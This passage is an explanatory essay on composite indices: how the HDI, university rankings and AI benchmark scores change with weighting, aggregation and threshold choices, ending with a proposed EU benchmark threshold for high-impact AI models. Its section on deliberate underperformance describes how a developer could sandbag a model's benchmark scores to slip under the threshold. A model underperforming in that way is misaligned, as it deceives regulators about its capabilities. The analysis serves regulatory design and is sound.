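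A well-known theorem limits this effect, since switching between two given machines changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be large, and 20 bits is enough to change a weight by a factor of a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, however poor it seems, there is a reference machine on which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, can also score close to the minimum if it was designed around a different machine from the one used for scoring.

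These machines are contrived, and a simple, widely used one might give sensible rankings. But someone would still have to decide which machines are simple enough. Leike and Hutter concluded that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

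## The Human Development Index and university rankings: how index builders test their choices

Economists and social statisticians have long debated how much each part of an index should count and whether strength in one part can offset weakness in another. The United Nations, governments and newspapers have ranked countries and universities with composite indices for decades, and critics have often objected that a different formula would have given a different ranking. Statisticians now have a standard way to check this, which is to recompute the index under many combinations of defensible choices, record how much the ranks change, and identify which choices changed them.

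### The Human Development Index changes its mean

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by income alone. The index rescales life expectancy, schooling and income per person from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight. Until 2009, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three. In 2010 it switched to the geometric mean, so that a good result on one measure would no longer fully make up for a bad result on another.

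UNDP also changed some of the underlying data that year, so comparing the published 2009 and 2010 ranks would mix several effects. Applying both the arithmetic and the geometric mean to the 2010 data isolates the effect of the formula. The table shows both results for the three countries ranked lowest of the 169 that year.

| Country | Health | Schooling | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
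|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| DR Congo | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Zimbabwe came last under the new formula, but it would have ranked above the other two countries under the old one because its schooling was much better.

Zimbabwe's income score was almost zero partly because UNDP had set the lower baseline at $163 per person a year, the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's own in 2008. Its income in the 2010 data was $176. A year later UNDP lowered the baseline to $100. That change alone would have raised Zimbabwe's geometric mean from 0.14 to 0.26 but its arithmetic mean only from 0.32 to 0.34, because the geometric mean is more sensitive to the baseline when a score is close to zero. Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would also have swapped places on the geometric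 mean.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula put very little value on longer life in the poorest countries. On the 2010 figures, an extra 50 cents of annual income per person would have offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe, compared with about $18 under the arithmetic mean. Both formulas imply a dollar value for a year of life, which few readers of the index would have known. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes the index's choice of three dimensions and its equal weights as normative, meaning that they depend on values as well as data.

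### Recomputing an index many times

The change of mean was one choice, but an index builder makes many, and they can affect one another. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed testing them together. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the ranks change as all the choices vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the changes. The method became a standard step in the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

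The handbook tries the method on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight equally weighted indicators, including patents, royalties and schooling. For 23 countries, it varies five choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Rescaling | Minimum to maximum; distance from the average; none |
| Indicators | All eight, or all but one |
| Combining them | Arithmetic mean; geometric mean; pairwise comparison |
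| Weighting | Experts share out points; experts compare indicators in pairs; each country gets its most favourable weights |
| Expert | Any one of 20 |

A computer picks an option at random for each choice, calculates the index, records every country's rank and starts again. After many rounds, each country has a spread of ranks instead of a single rank.

For each pair of countries, pairwise comparison adds up the weights of the indicators on which each country does better than the other, ignoring by how much. Finland and the United States each do better on four of the eight indicators, so they tie. The final ranking is the one that agrees best with all of these comparisons.

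The benefit-of-the-doubt method, which gives each country its most favourable weights, can let too many competitors tie for first, even though it seems to avoid arguments about weights. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) used it to score how efficiently 39 organizations spend money on AI models. Seven got a perfect score, several of them because the method put nearly all the weight on the one measure where they did best.

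On average, countries in the handbook's test moved almost three places from their published rank. The method of combining the indicators had a large effect even with equal weights throughout:

| Country | Rank, arithmetic mean | Rank, geometric mean | Rank, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Singapore | 8 | 18 | 12 |
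| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 |

South Korea had four times Finland's patents per million people, but less than a tenth of its royalties. An arithmetic mean lets the patents make up for the royalties, which a geometric mean mostly prevents. Countries in the middle of the table moved most, while those at the top and bottom were fairly stable. The handbook concludes that the index would not be a robust measure of technological achievement if experts really disagreed this widely about how to build it.

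### Dividing the variation among the choices

To find out which choices matter, the handbook uses Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the results. The first-order index of a choice is the share of the variance that comes from that choice alone:

*S*ᵢ = V(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / V(*Y*)

*Y* is the result, such as a country's rank, and *X*ᵢ is the choice being tested. For each option of *X*ᵢ, the analyst averages the results over all the other choices, which gives the expectation E. The index is the variance V of these averages divided by the variance of all the results. It is zero if the average is the same for every option.

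The total index also includes interactions, the cases in which one choice matters more or less depending on another:

*S*ₜᵢ = E(V[*Y* | all choices except *X*ᵢ]) / V(*Y*)

To calculate the total index for a choice, the analyst fixes every other choice, measures the remaining variance, and averages it over all the ways of fixing them. If the total index is well above the first-order index, the choice affects the result mainly in combination with others.

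The table gives both indices for the average number of places countries moved. In the second test, the handbook used only the arithmetic mean, included 72 countries and estimated any missing data.

| Choice | First test: first-order | First test: total | Second test: first-order | Second test: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | 0.25 | 0.43 | fixed | fixed |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
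| Expert | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Weighting | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Rescaling | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Missing data | not tested | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The first-order indices in the first test add up to only 0.5, so half of the variance came from interactions. The choice of expert explains 7% of the variance by itself but 40% when its interactions with other choices are included. This is partly because the choice of expert makes no difference when each country gets its most favourable weights. Someone who changed one choice at a time could easily conclude that the expert hardly mattered.

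METR's tests of its own time horizon show a small interaction of the same kind. Using only private tasks and correcting for noisy human times would together have cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 4 hours 35 minutes if their effects were independent. With both changes, METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes.

The ranks became much more stable once the handbook used only the arithmetic mean to combine the indicators. It therefore recommends that developers agree on how to combine the indicators before they debate other choices.

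The handbook's near-zero figures for rescaling come from a test that tried only mild changes of scale. Its options used the same countries' data to set the scale, and rescaling cannot affect pairwise comparison, which ignores the size of differences. The test included nothing like the change of human baseline in the Atari results, where replacing a games tester with a world-record holder stretched the scale by a different factor in every game and cut one of Rainbow's scores from 26,617% to 0.6%. A low index for rescaling in one study is therefore not a reason to skip the check in another.

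### Why equal weights can have unequal influence

An indicator's weight is also a poor guide to how much the indicator affects the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted one third. They measure an indicator's influence by the squared correlation between that indicator and the total score.

Suppose first that the three parts are unrelated, but publication scores vary much more between people, with seven times the variance of the others. Publications then have an influence of 0.78, and teaching and administration 0.016 each. The dean could fix this by giving every part the same variance. But if good teachers also tend to be good administrators, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores, the influence of publications is 0.23 and that of each of the others is 0.66. A researcher could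 fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although the formula treats them equally. (The figures add up to more than 1 because teaching and administration overlap.)

University rankings have the same problem. For the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, Paruolo and colleagues estimated how much the variance of the total scores would fall, on average, if they held an indicator fixed. This is the first-order index again, applied to data on universities instead of to the builder's choices.

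| Indicator | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of academics | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Survey of recruiters | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Citations per member of staff | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Teacher–student ratio | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| International students | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| International staff | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Citations have twice the influence of the teacher–student ratio, although the two have the same weight. The survey of recruiters has half the weight of the teacher–student ratio but nearly three times its influence, presumably because recruiters and academics favour many of the same universities. Changing the weights often cannot correct these mismatches. Paruolo and colleagues show that in most of the indices they studied, no set of positive weights would give every indicator its stated importance.

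University rankings have affected policy debates. In *Rickety numbers* (2011), Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli tested these rankings by recomputing them under many different assumptions, and found that most universities' positions were too volatile for reliable comparisons. Citing that study, Paruolo and colleagues warn that a government might merge universities just because a popular ranking favours large ones.

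The AGI score gives every domain a weight of 10%, but the domains contributed unequally to the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Reasoning contributed 7 points, and mathematics and auditory processing contributed 6 each. Speed, long-term storage and retrieval contributed nothing because the two models scored the same on them. These figures describe only one comparison, and each domain's influence could change once a third model is scored.

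### What audits look like now

Outside audits are routine for some large indices. The Joint Research Centre audited the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries by innovation for the 13th year running in 2023, and added an interval to each country's rank (WIPO, *Global Innovation Index 2023*, 2023). Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues report a more recent audit in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (2025).

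A 2026 audit shows how much depends on which alternatives the intervals include. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent check of its index, which scores 135 countries on how they govern AI. The auditors computed 47 rankings. They produced 42 by combining seven ways of rescaling with three sets of weights and two means, and the other five by using only the order of countries on each measure.

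The geometric mean changed the ranks more than any other choice, especially with equal weights, even though the auditors used a softened version. Many countries score zero on some indicators because AI policy is new, and a plain geometric mean gives a total of zero if any score is zero. The auditors therefore added 50 to each of the three main scores, took the geometric mean, and subtracted 50. With equal weights, a hypothetical country scoring 90, 90 and 0 would get 60 from the arithmetic mean, 49 from the softened mean and 0 from the plain geometric mean.

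The published intervals use only 15 calculations based on the arithmetic mean, and drop each country's highest and lowest rank. Norway stays first throughout, China is 42nd with an interval from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa is 77th with an interval from 48th to 79th. Adeleke and colleagues explain that these intervals are easier to interpret and fit the method they chose for the index, but a reader who looks only at the intervals will think the ranks are more certain than the audit found. Even when the audit considered only linear methods, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places.

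Using a geometric mean sometimes changes rankings less than this. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) ranks countries by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI. Its arithmetic and geometric rankings had a correlation of 0.98, and countries moved by 1.1 places on average. Italy moved the most, from 24th to 29th, because it scored 55 for its research environment but only 5 for how prepared its professionals were.

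The same index sorts countries into tiers, which can change even when the ranking is stable. When its developers gave two categories 30% of the weight each and the other four 10% each, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the original, but ten countries changed tier. A change that lowers every score by about the same amount can push many scores below a fixed threshold without changing their order.

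### Counting the poor

The usual measure of poverty is a threshold count, so economists have long studied the faults of such counts. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1976 that the share of people below a poverty line does not change when the poor get poorer. This measure also gives a government that wants a better figure a reason to help people just below the line instead of those far below it. A developer who wants a higher threshold count for an AI agent has a similar reason to work on tasks where the agent scores 48% and ignore those where it scores 5%.

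Sabina Alkire and James Foster extended the poverty count to several kinds of hardship. Their method uses one threshold to determine whether a person is deprived on each indicator, such as schooling or clean water, and another for how many deprivations make someone poor. UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index uses a version of this method and counts people as poor if they are deprived on at least a third of the weighted indicators. A rule that required safeguards for any agent reaching half of expert level on three out of five tasks would have the same structure, with one threshold for each task and another for the number of tasks.

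Alkire and Foster multiply the share of people who are poor, *H*, by the average share of deprivations that the poor suffer, *A*:

adjusted count = *H* × *A*

Suppose four out of ten people are poor, and each of the four is deprived on four of ten equally weighted indicators. *H* is then 40%, *A* is 40%, and the adjusted count is 16%. If one of the four becomes deprived on eight indicators, *H* stays at 40%, but *A* rises to 50% and the adjusted count to 20%. The adjusted count still doesn't reflect how severe each deprivation is, so it stays the same if someone who already eats too little has to eat even less. A further version multiplies the adjusted count by the average depth of the deprivations, but it needs measured amounts instead of yes-or-no answers.

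AI researchers already have a measure equivalent to that last step, called the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a target score. Rainbow's gap of 16 points on 57 Atari games is the share of games on which it scored below the human tester (25%) multiplied by its average shortfall on those games (65%). Publishing both figures requires no further testing if the scores are already available, and it removes the worst fault of the count.

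For a dangerous ability, a simple count leaves out how far an agent scores above the threshold. An agent that barely reaches half of an expert's level counts the same as one that far surpasses the expert.

### Gato's score, calculated eight ways

The index builders' method also works on Gato, at least for part of its task pool. Reed and colleagues published how many tasks Gato passed at 50% and at 80% of the expert's score in three environments: Meta-World, the DM Control Suite and BabyAI. With these counts, we can vary whether the threshold is 50% or 80%, whether each task or each environment counts equally, and whether the pool includes BabyAI.

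The calculation has to treat BabyAI success rates as percentages of the expert's score. The paper gives these rates for the three weakest levels, 59%, 74% and 75%, so all 46 levels pass at 50% and 43 pass at 80%. With equal weight per task and BabyAI included, for example, the share of tasks that pass at 50% is (44 + 21 + 46) / 121 = 91.7%.

| Threshold | Weighting | With BabyAI | Without BabyAI |
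|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | By task | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 50% | By environment | 89.3% | 83.9% |
| 80% | By task | 79.3% | 70.7% |
| 80% | By environment | 77.1% | 68.9% |

The results run from 69% to 92% for the same agent and the same attempts. The four results at the 50% threshold average 87.9%, and the four at 80% average 74.0%, a difference of 13.9 points. Each of these averages lies about 6.95 points from the overall mean of 80.9%, so their variance is 6.95², or 48.3. The variance of all eight results is 61.9, and the first-order index for the threshold is 48.3 / 61.9, or 78%. The same calculation for the other choices gives:

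| Choice | Average difference | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 13.9 points | 77.9% |
| Pool | 6.8 points | 18.8% |
| Weighting | 2.3 points | 2.2% |
| Interactions | | 1.1% |

The choices barely interact here, unlike in the handbook's example, so changing one at a time would have given nearly the same results. The largest interaction is between the threshold and the pool. Raising the threshold lowers Gato's score by about 12 points with BabyAI in the pool and by 15 to 16 without it, because only three BabyAI levels pass the lower threshold but fail the higher one.

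These shares apply only to these options and these data. If the threshold were fixed at 50%, the choice of pool would account for 80% of the remaining variance and the weighting for 20%. If the choice of pool were whether to include the DM Control Suite, with BabyAI always included, the results would range from 77% to 99%, the threshold's share would fall to 71%, and the pool's would rise to over 27%.

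Weighting's small share also depends on which environments have published counts. The three that do have 45, 30 and 46 tasks, so counting by task or by environment makes little difference. The calculation leaves out DeepMind Lab, which has 254 levels. The choice of tasks also matters less here than it would for Gato as a whole, because Gato did well on most of these 121 tasks. Among the 221 tasks outside these three environments and DeepMind Lab, it passed at most 58% at the 50% threshold. Switching from the 121 tasks to the 221 would therefore change the score by at least 34 points, more than twice the effect of the threshold.

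A rule-maker can use such a table without deciding which version is right. A rule that applied to any agent that passed 65% of these tasks would cover Gato under all eight versions. If the threshold were 75%, the rule would cover Gato under six, and developers and regulators could expect to argue about the other two.

### What recomputing cannot settle

According to *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Saltelli has argued that an index without careful sensitivity tests can be "constructed to tell any story". But the tests can also be selective, because the analyst decides which options are defensible, and someone who wants a stable result can leave out options that would change it. Publishing the list of options lets critics add their own and rerun the calculation.

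The method also can't identify the right weights. It can show that a ranking depends on how much speed counts compared with mathematics, but how much each should count depends on what the score is for. Averaging over all the options still requires deciding which options to include. The mean of Gato's eight results is 80.9%, but adding a 90% threshold would lower it, and the data don't determine whether that threshold belongs in the list.

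Missing indicators are even harder to deal with, because leaving out one indicator at a time tests only how much the existing ones matter. The Shanghai ranking of universities measures the quality of education by how many alumni have won major prizes, such as the Nobel. Reweighting its six indicators would not reveal how well an ordinary lecturer teaches. Similarly, recalculating Atari scores cannot show whether an agent can write a report. If every human time in METR's suite were double the correct value, every alternative fit would contain the same error.

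### Diversity against stability

A score meant to show generality needs varied tasks, but variety makes rankings less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models. It defines diversity as how much the tasks disagree about the ranking, and sensitivity as how much the overall ranking moves after a change that should be irrelevant. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package based on this research, gives two examples of such changes: adding a weak model and making an inconsequential change to a metric.

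An invented example shows how adding a weak model can reverse the order of two others. Model A beats model B on three tasks, and B beats A on two. The overall ranking goes by average rank, so A leads by 1.4 to 1.6. Then a third model, C, enters. It comes last on the three tasks that A won, but it falls between B and A on the other two:

| | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
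| Model A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| Model B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| Model C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is the worst of the three. If A had beaten B on every task, no third model could have reversed their order.

The problem is related to a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, keep the order of two candidates independent of the others, and avoid making one voter a dictator. The theorem does not apply to a benchmark that uses the sizes of scores as well as their order, but such a benchmark has to put different tasks on a common scale. Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. They found that the rankings were highly unstable, and that the more diverse a benchmark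 was, the more its ranking changed after trivial alterations.

Atari games are at the stable end of this trade-off, because agents that do well on one game tend to do well on many others. That correlation makes the ranking easier to trust but weakens the case for calling the winner general.

The trade-off is a problem mainly for rankings. If evaluators fix the baselines in advance, adding a new model cannot change another model's normalized score or threshold count. Adding a model can change other models' scores when the scale runs from the worst competitor to the best, an option tried in the first Atari paper. Fixed baselines therefore remove one source of instability, even when the benchmark is very diverse. However, results can still change with the metric, and evaluators still have to choose the baselines.

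## The European proposal for a benchmark threshold on high-impact capabilities

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, so regulators need a way to decide which models those are. In 2025 three researchers proposed using a composite index of benchmark scores. They published their results for 33 models, so readers can check where the threshold falls and what would change it.

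### The legal definition

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can use benchmarks, among other tools, to judge this. The European Commission can also classify a model this way if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The company behind such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure against cyberattacks.

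The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Companies must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that they will. According to the Commission, a company can rebut the presumption with evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A company need not notify anyone about a model below the threshold unless the Commission designates that model.

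Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold, and both thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. One number may not predict all three equally well.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but the most suitable approach for now. They treat 10²³ operations, a lower threshold than the one for high-impact capabilities, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. In one of their examples, a model trained only to transcribe speech could use ten times that much compute and still not be general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A footnote adds that the Commission may later take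 benchmarks into account when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

### Six benchmarks

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) set out a method for measuring capabilities more directly. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it presents their own opinion, not Commission policy. They consider only whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk.

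They suggest six benchmarks that a regulator could use:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, through questions with ten possible answers |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard questions that can take a human expert over 30 minutes |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a set of mathematics problems |
| HumanEval | Simple programming |
| SWE-Bench-verified, 50 tasks | Programming as an agent |
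| MLE-Bench, "lite" version | Machine-learning engineering as an agent |

The proposal's criteria favour benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public and cheap. A benchmark is probably too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. A group of experts could oversee the selection.

The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks, so it includes no agent tasks, although Hobbhahn and colleagues think the full set should have at least one agent benchmark and probably several.

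### Principal component analysis

The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many related measurements to a few numbers. The input is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst first rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are more spread out.

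Each model can then be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud of points is longest. Mathematically, it is the set of weights *w* that gives the weighted sum of the rescaled scores the largest possible variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. A model's score is its position along that direction:

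score = Σ *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's result on benchmark *i*, and *m*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the average and standard deviation of all the models' results on it.

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the first principal component orders models roughly from weak to strong. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. It accounts for 69% of the variance in their data, and the next two components account for 18% and 6%. The four benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component: 26.4% for MMLU-Pro, 25.1% each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 23.3% for HumanEval.

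Combining the weights with the averages and standard deviations gives an equation for raw scores between 0 and 1. It multiplies each raw score by a fixed number (2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval), adds the four results and subtracts 5.25.

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, this gives

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

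The published score is 0.993, because the printed weights are rounded. A score of zero is the average of the 33 models.

A point on GPQA-diamond counts 1.65 times as much as a point on HumanEval, although their shares of the weight are nearly equal. This is because the models' scores vary less on GPQA-diamond. The published weights imply a standard deviation of about 15 points on GPQA-diamond and 24 on HumanEval.

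### Where the line falls

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference model, so any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. They call this choice arbitrary and leave the actual choice of reference model to the regulator. Nine of the 33 models meet this threshold. The table shows some of them and a few that fall short.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
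|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.779 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.108 |
| **GPT-4o** | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | **0.993** |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |

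Hobbhahn and colleagues make clear that the data are rough. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st because it kept running out of space before answering. The small Llama 2 7B is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview, which cannot be right. That figure may be one of the few missing results that the team estimated. Such errors affect every model's score, because the averages, standard deviations and weights all come from the same table.

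The result does not depend heavily on the statistics. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, with either equal weights or weights chosen by the regulator. With equal weights, the same nine models reach GPT-4o's level. This version would be easier to explain in a dispute, and they recommend it if the regulator wants a simple method.

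To save money, the proposal also includes testing models in steps, with illustrative cut-offs. The first step excludes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second requires 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both steps take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. If models must meet both cut-offs in the second step, 11 of the 33 pass both steps, including all nine that reach the high-impact threshold.

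### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random noise to the scores, leaving out benchmarks, and leaving out models. They measured the effect with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. A tau of 1 means an identical ranking.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5, 5 or 10 points | 0.966, 0.913, 0.818 |
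| Without MMLU-Pro | 0.913 |
| Without GPQA-diamond | 0.928 |
| Without MATH-level-5 | 0.920 |
| Without HumanEval | 0.932 |
| Without two benchmarks (six combinations) | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| Without 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 models (averages of 100 random draws) | 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.993, 0.978, 0.813 |

For the largest noise level, the study gives both 0.7208 and 0.8182. The second is probably right because it corresponds to exactly 48 swaps among the 528 pairs, while the first does not correspond to a whole number of swaps. When two benchmarks are missing, the lowest value is 0.799, which comes from dropping MMLU-Pro and HumanEval.

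The study calls the method "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", although its annex describes the tests as preliminary. The overall ranking is stable, but a legal threshold depends on the few models near it, and a tau calculated over all 33 models gives little information about those few.

Mistral Large, for example, scores only 0.051 below GPT-4o. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark, the smallest amount tested, would move its score by about 0.13 in a typical case. That would lift it over a fixed threshold about a third of the time.

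Leaving out a benchmark also changes which models meet the threshold. In the next table, the remaining benchmarks keep their published weights, and each model is again compared with GPT-4o. The last two rows instead use all four benchmarks but change the reference model.

| Version | Models at or above the line | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks, GPT-4o as reference | 9 | |
| Without MMLU-Pro | 11 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini join |
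| Without GPQA-diamond | 10 | Mistral Large joins |
| Without MATH-level-5 | 8 | Qwen2.5-72B drops out |
| Without HumanEval | 10 | Mistral Large joins |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as reference | 6 | Three models drop out |
| o1-preview as reference | 2 | Seven models drop out |

Every omission moves at least one model across the threshold, and Mistral Large would be covered in three of the four cases. The choice of reference model matters much more than the omissions. The study's tests change one thing at a time, so they can't measure how the choices interact, as the Sobol indices used for country rankings can.

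### Shared ability and dangerous ability

The first principal component captures what the benchmarks have in common, so it is suitable for measuring general capability. However, a dangerous ability may not follow the general trend.

Suppose a regulator added a fifth benchmark measuring how much a model helps someone grow a dangerous virus. If its scores were uncorrelated with the other four, the first component would give it zero weight, even if the results were alarming. The published figures imply an average correlation of about 0.6 between the existing benchmarks. If the new one had a correlation of 0.2 with each of them, it would get about 10% of the weight, half the 20% it would get under equal weighting.

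Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks that are as diverse as possible and that measure abilities the regulator cares about. The method gives little weight to a benchmark that differs from the rest, so diversity alone doesn't solve this problem. Letting the regulator set the weights, as the simpler version allows, would help more. Hobbhahn and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what the component means, and that earlier studies of this kind found between one and three main factors, depending on the models and benchmarks.

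### A line that moves

Benchmarks become less useful for distinguishing between models as scores approach 100%. A model with perfect scores on all four benchmarks would get 4.90. If the reference model scored 96% on each, the threshold would be 4.49, and no model could exceed it by more than 0.41. That is less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini in the published table, so even a far more capable model would look only slightly better than the reference.

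Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum. This rule may replace benchmarks too late. It would keep HumanEval, since the top three models in the table score 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, but the researchers consider it plausible that HumanEval no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Mislabelled questions can also make the true maximum lower than 100%, and the researchers would let the regulator adjust for that.

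They recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. By July 2025, they already thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Updating the reference keeps the threshold close to the most advanced models, but it also removes older models from the category. With o1-preview as the reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, although any ability it had to help someone plan an attack would remain.

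Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that models will drop out in this way. The problem comes from the law, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission likewise ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", while recognizing that some less advanced models may pose it too. A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more models every year, including many that are no longer exceptional.

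### Deliberate underperformance

A company that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to make its model score badly. It could train the model to do worse on the chosen benchmarks, or test it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues offer several answers to the concern that companies could manipulate their scores. Low scores would hurt a company's reputation, since customers use the same benchmarks to compare models. The rules should forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower scores, and statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose companies that do it. Detailed instructions would leave little room for manipulation on question-and-answer tests, though Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that agent tests are easier to manipulate. If the regulator gets much better results with the method the company claims to have used, the regulator's results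 should count. The regulator could also keep some test questions hidden.

These measures would probably stop a leading company from pretending that its best model is mediocre. They would work less well for models near the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B could drop below the threshold by losing 3.6 points on GPQA-diamond, or about seven of its 198 questions. Few customers would notice, and a statistical test could hardly distinguish the loss from chance. A company could also advertise a higher score from a more elaborate setup than the regulator prescribes.

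Testing in steps makes the problem worse. Under the overall equation, o3-mini could score zero on MMLU-Pro and still exceed the threshold because of its other results. But if the regulator tests in steps, a drop from 79.2% to just under 65% on MMLU-Pro would exclude it before it took another test. A model that was not deliberately underperforming could be missed in the same way. If it scored 64% on MMLU-Pro and 100% on the other three tests, its overall score would be 3.96, higher than that of any model in the table, but the regulator would never calculate it. The regulator could avoid both problems by moving a model to the next step if it scores high on any early test.

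### Adding a test for danger

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that capability scores aren't enough to evaluate systemic risks. A highly capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and a model less capable than the best ones may still help with cyberattacks or weapons. Vanschoren, who also helped write the capability proposal, therefore suggests two triggers, one for general capability and another for harmful behaviour on safety benchmarks. A separate study covers a third criterion, how many people a model reaches.

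To limit costs, Vanschoren would give every general-purpose model a cheap capability test and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed the capability threshold, and those meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to detailed safety tests. This order partly undermines the reason for having a second trigger. A mediocre chatbot with unusual knowledge of pathogens could fall below the capability threshold and raise no concern about manipulation or loss of control, so it might never reach the biological test. A short biological test in the first round would reduce that risk.

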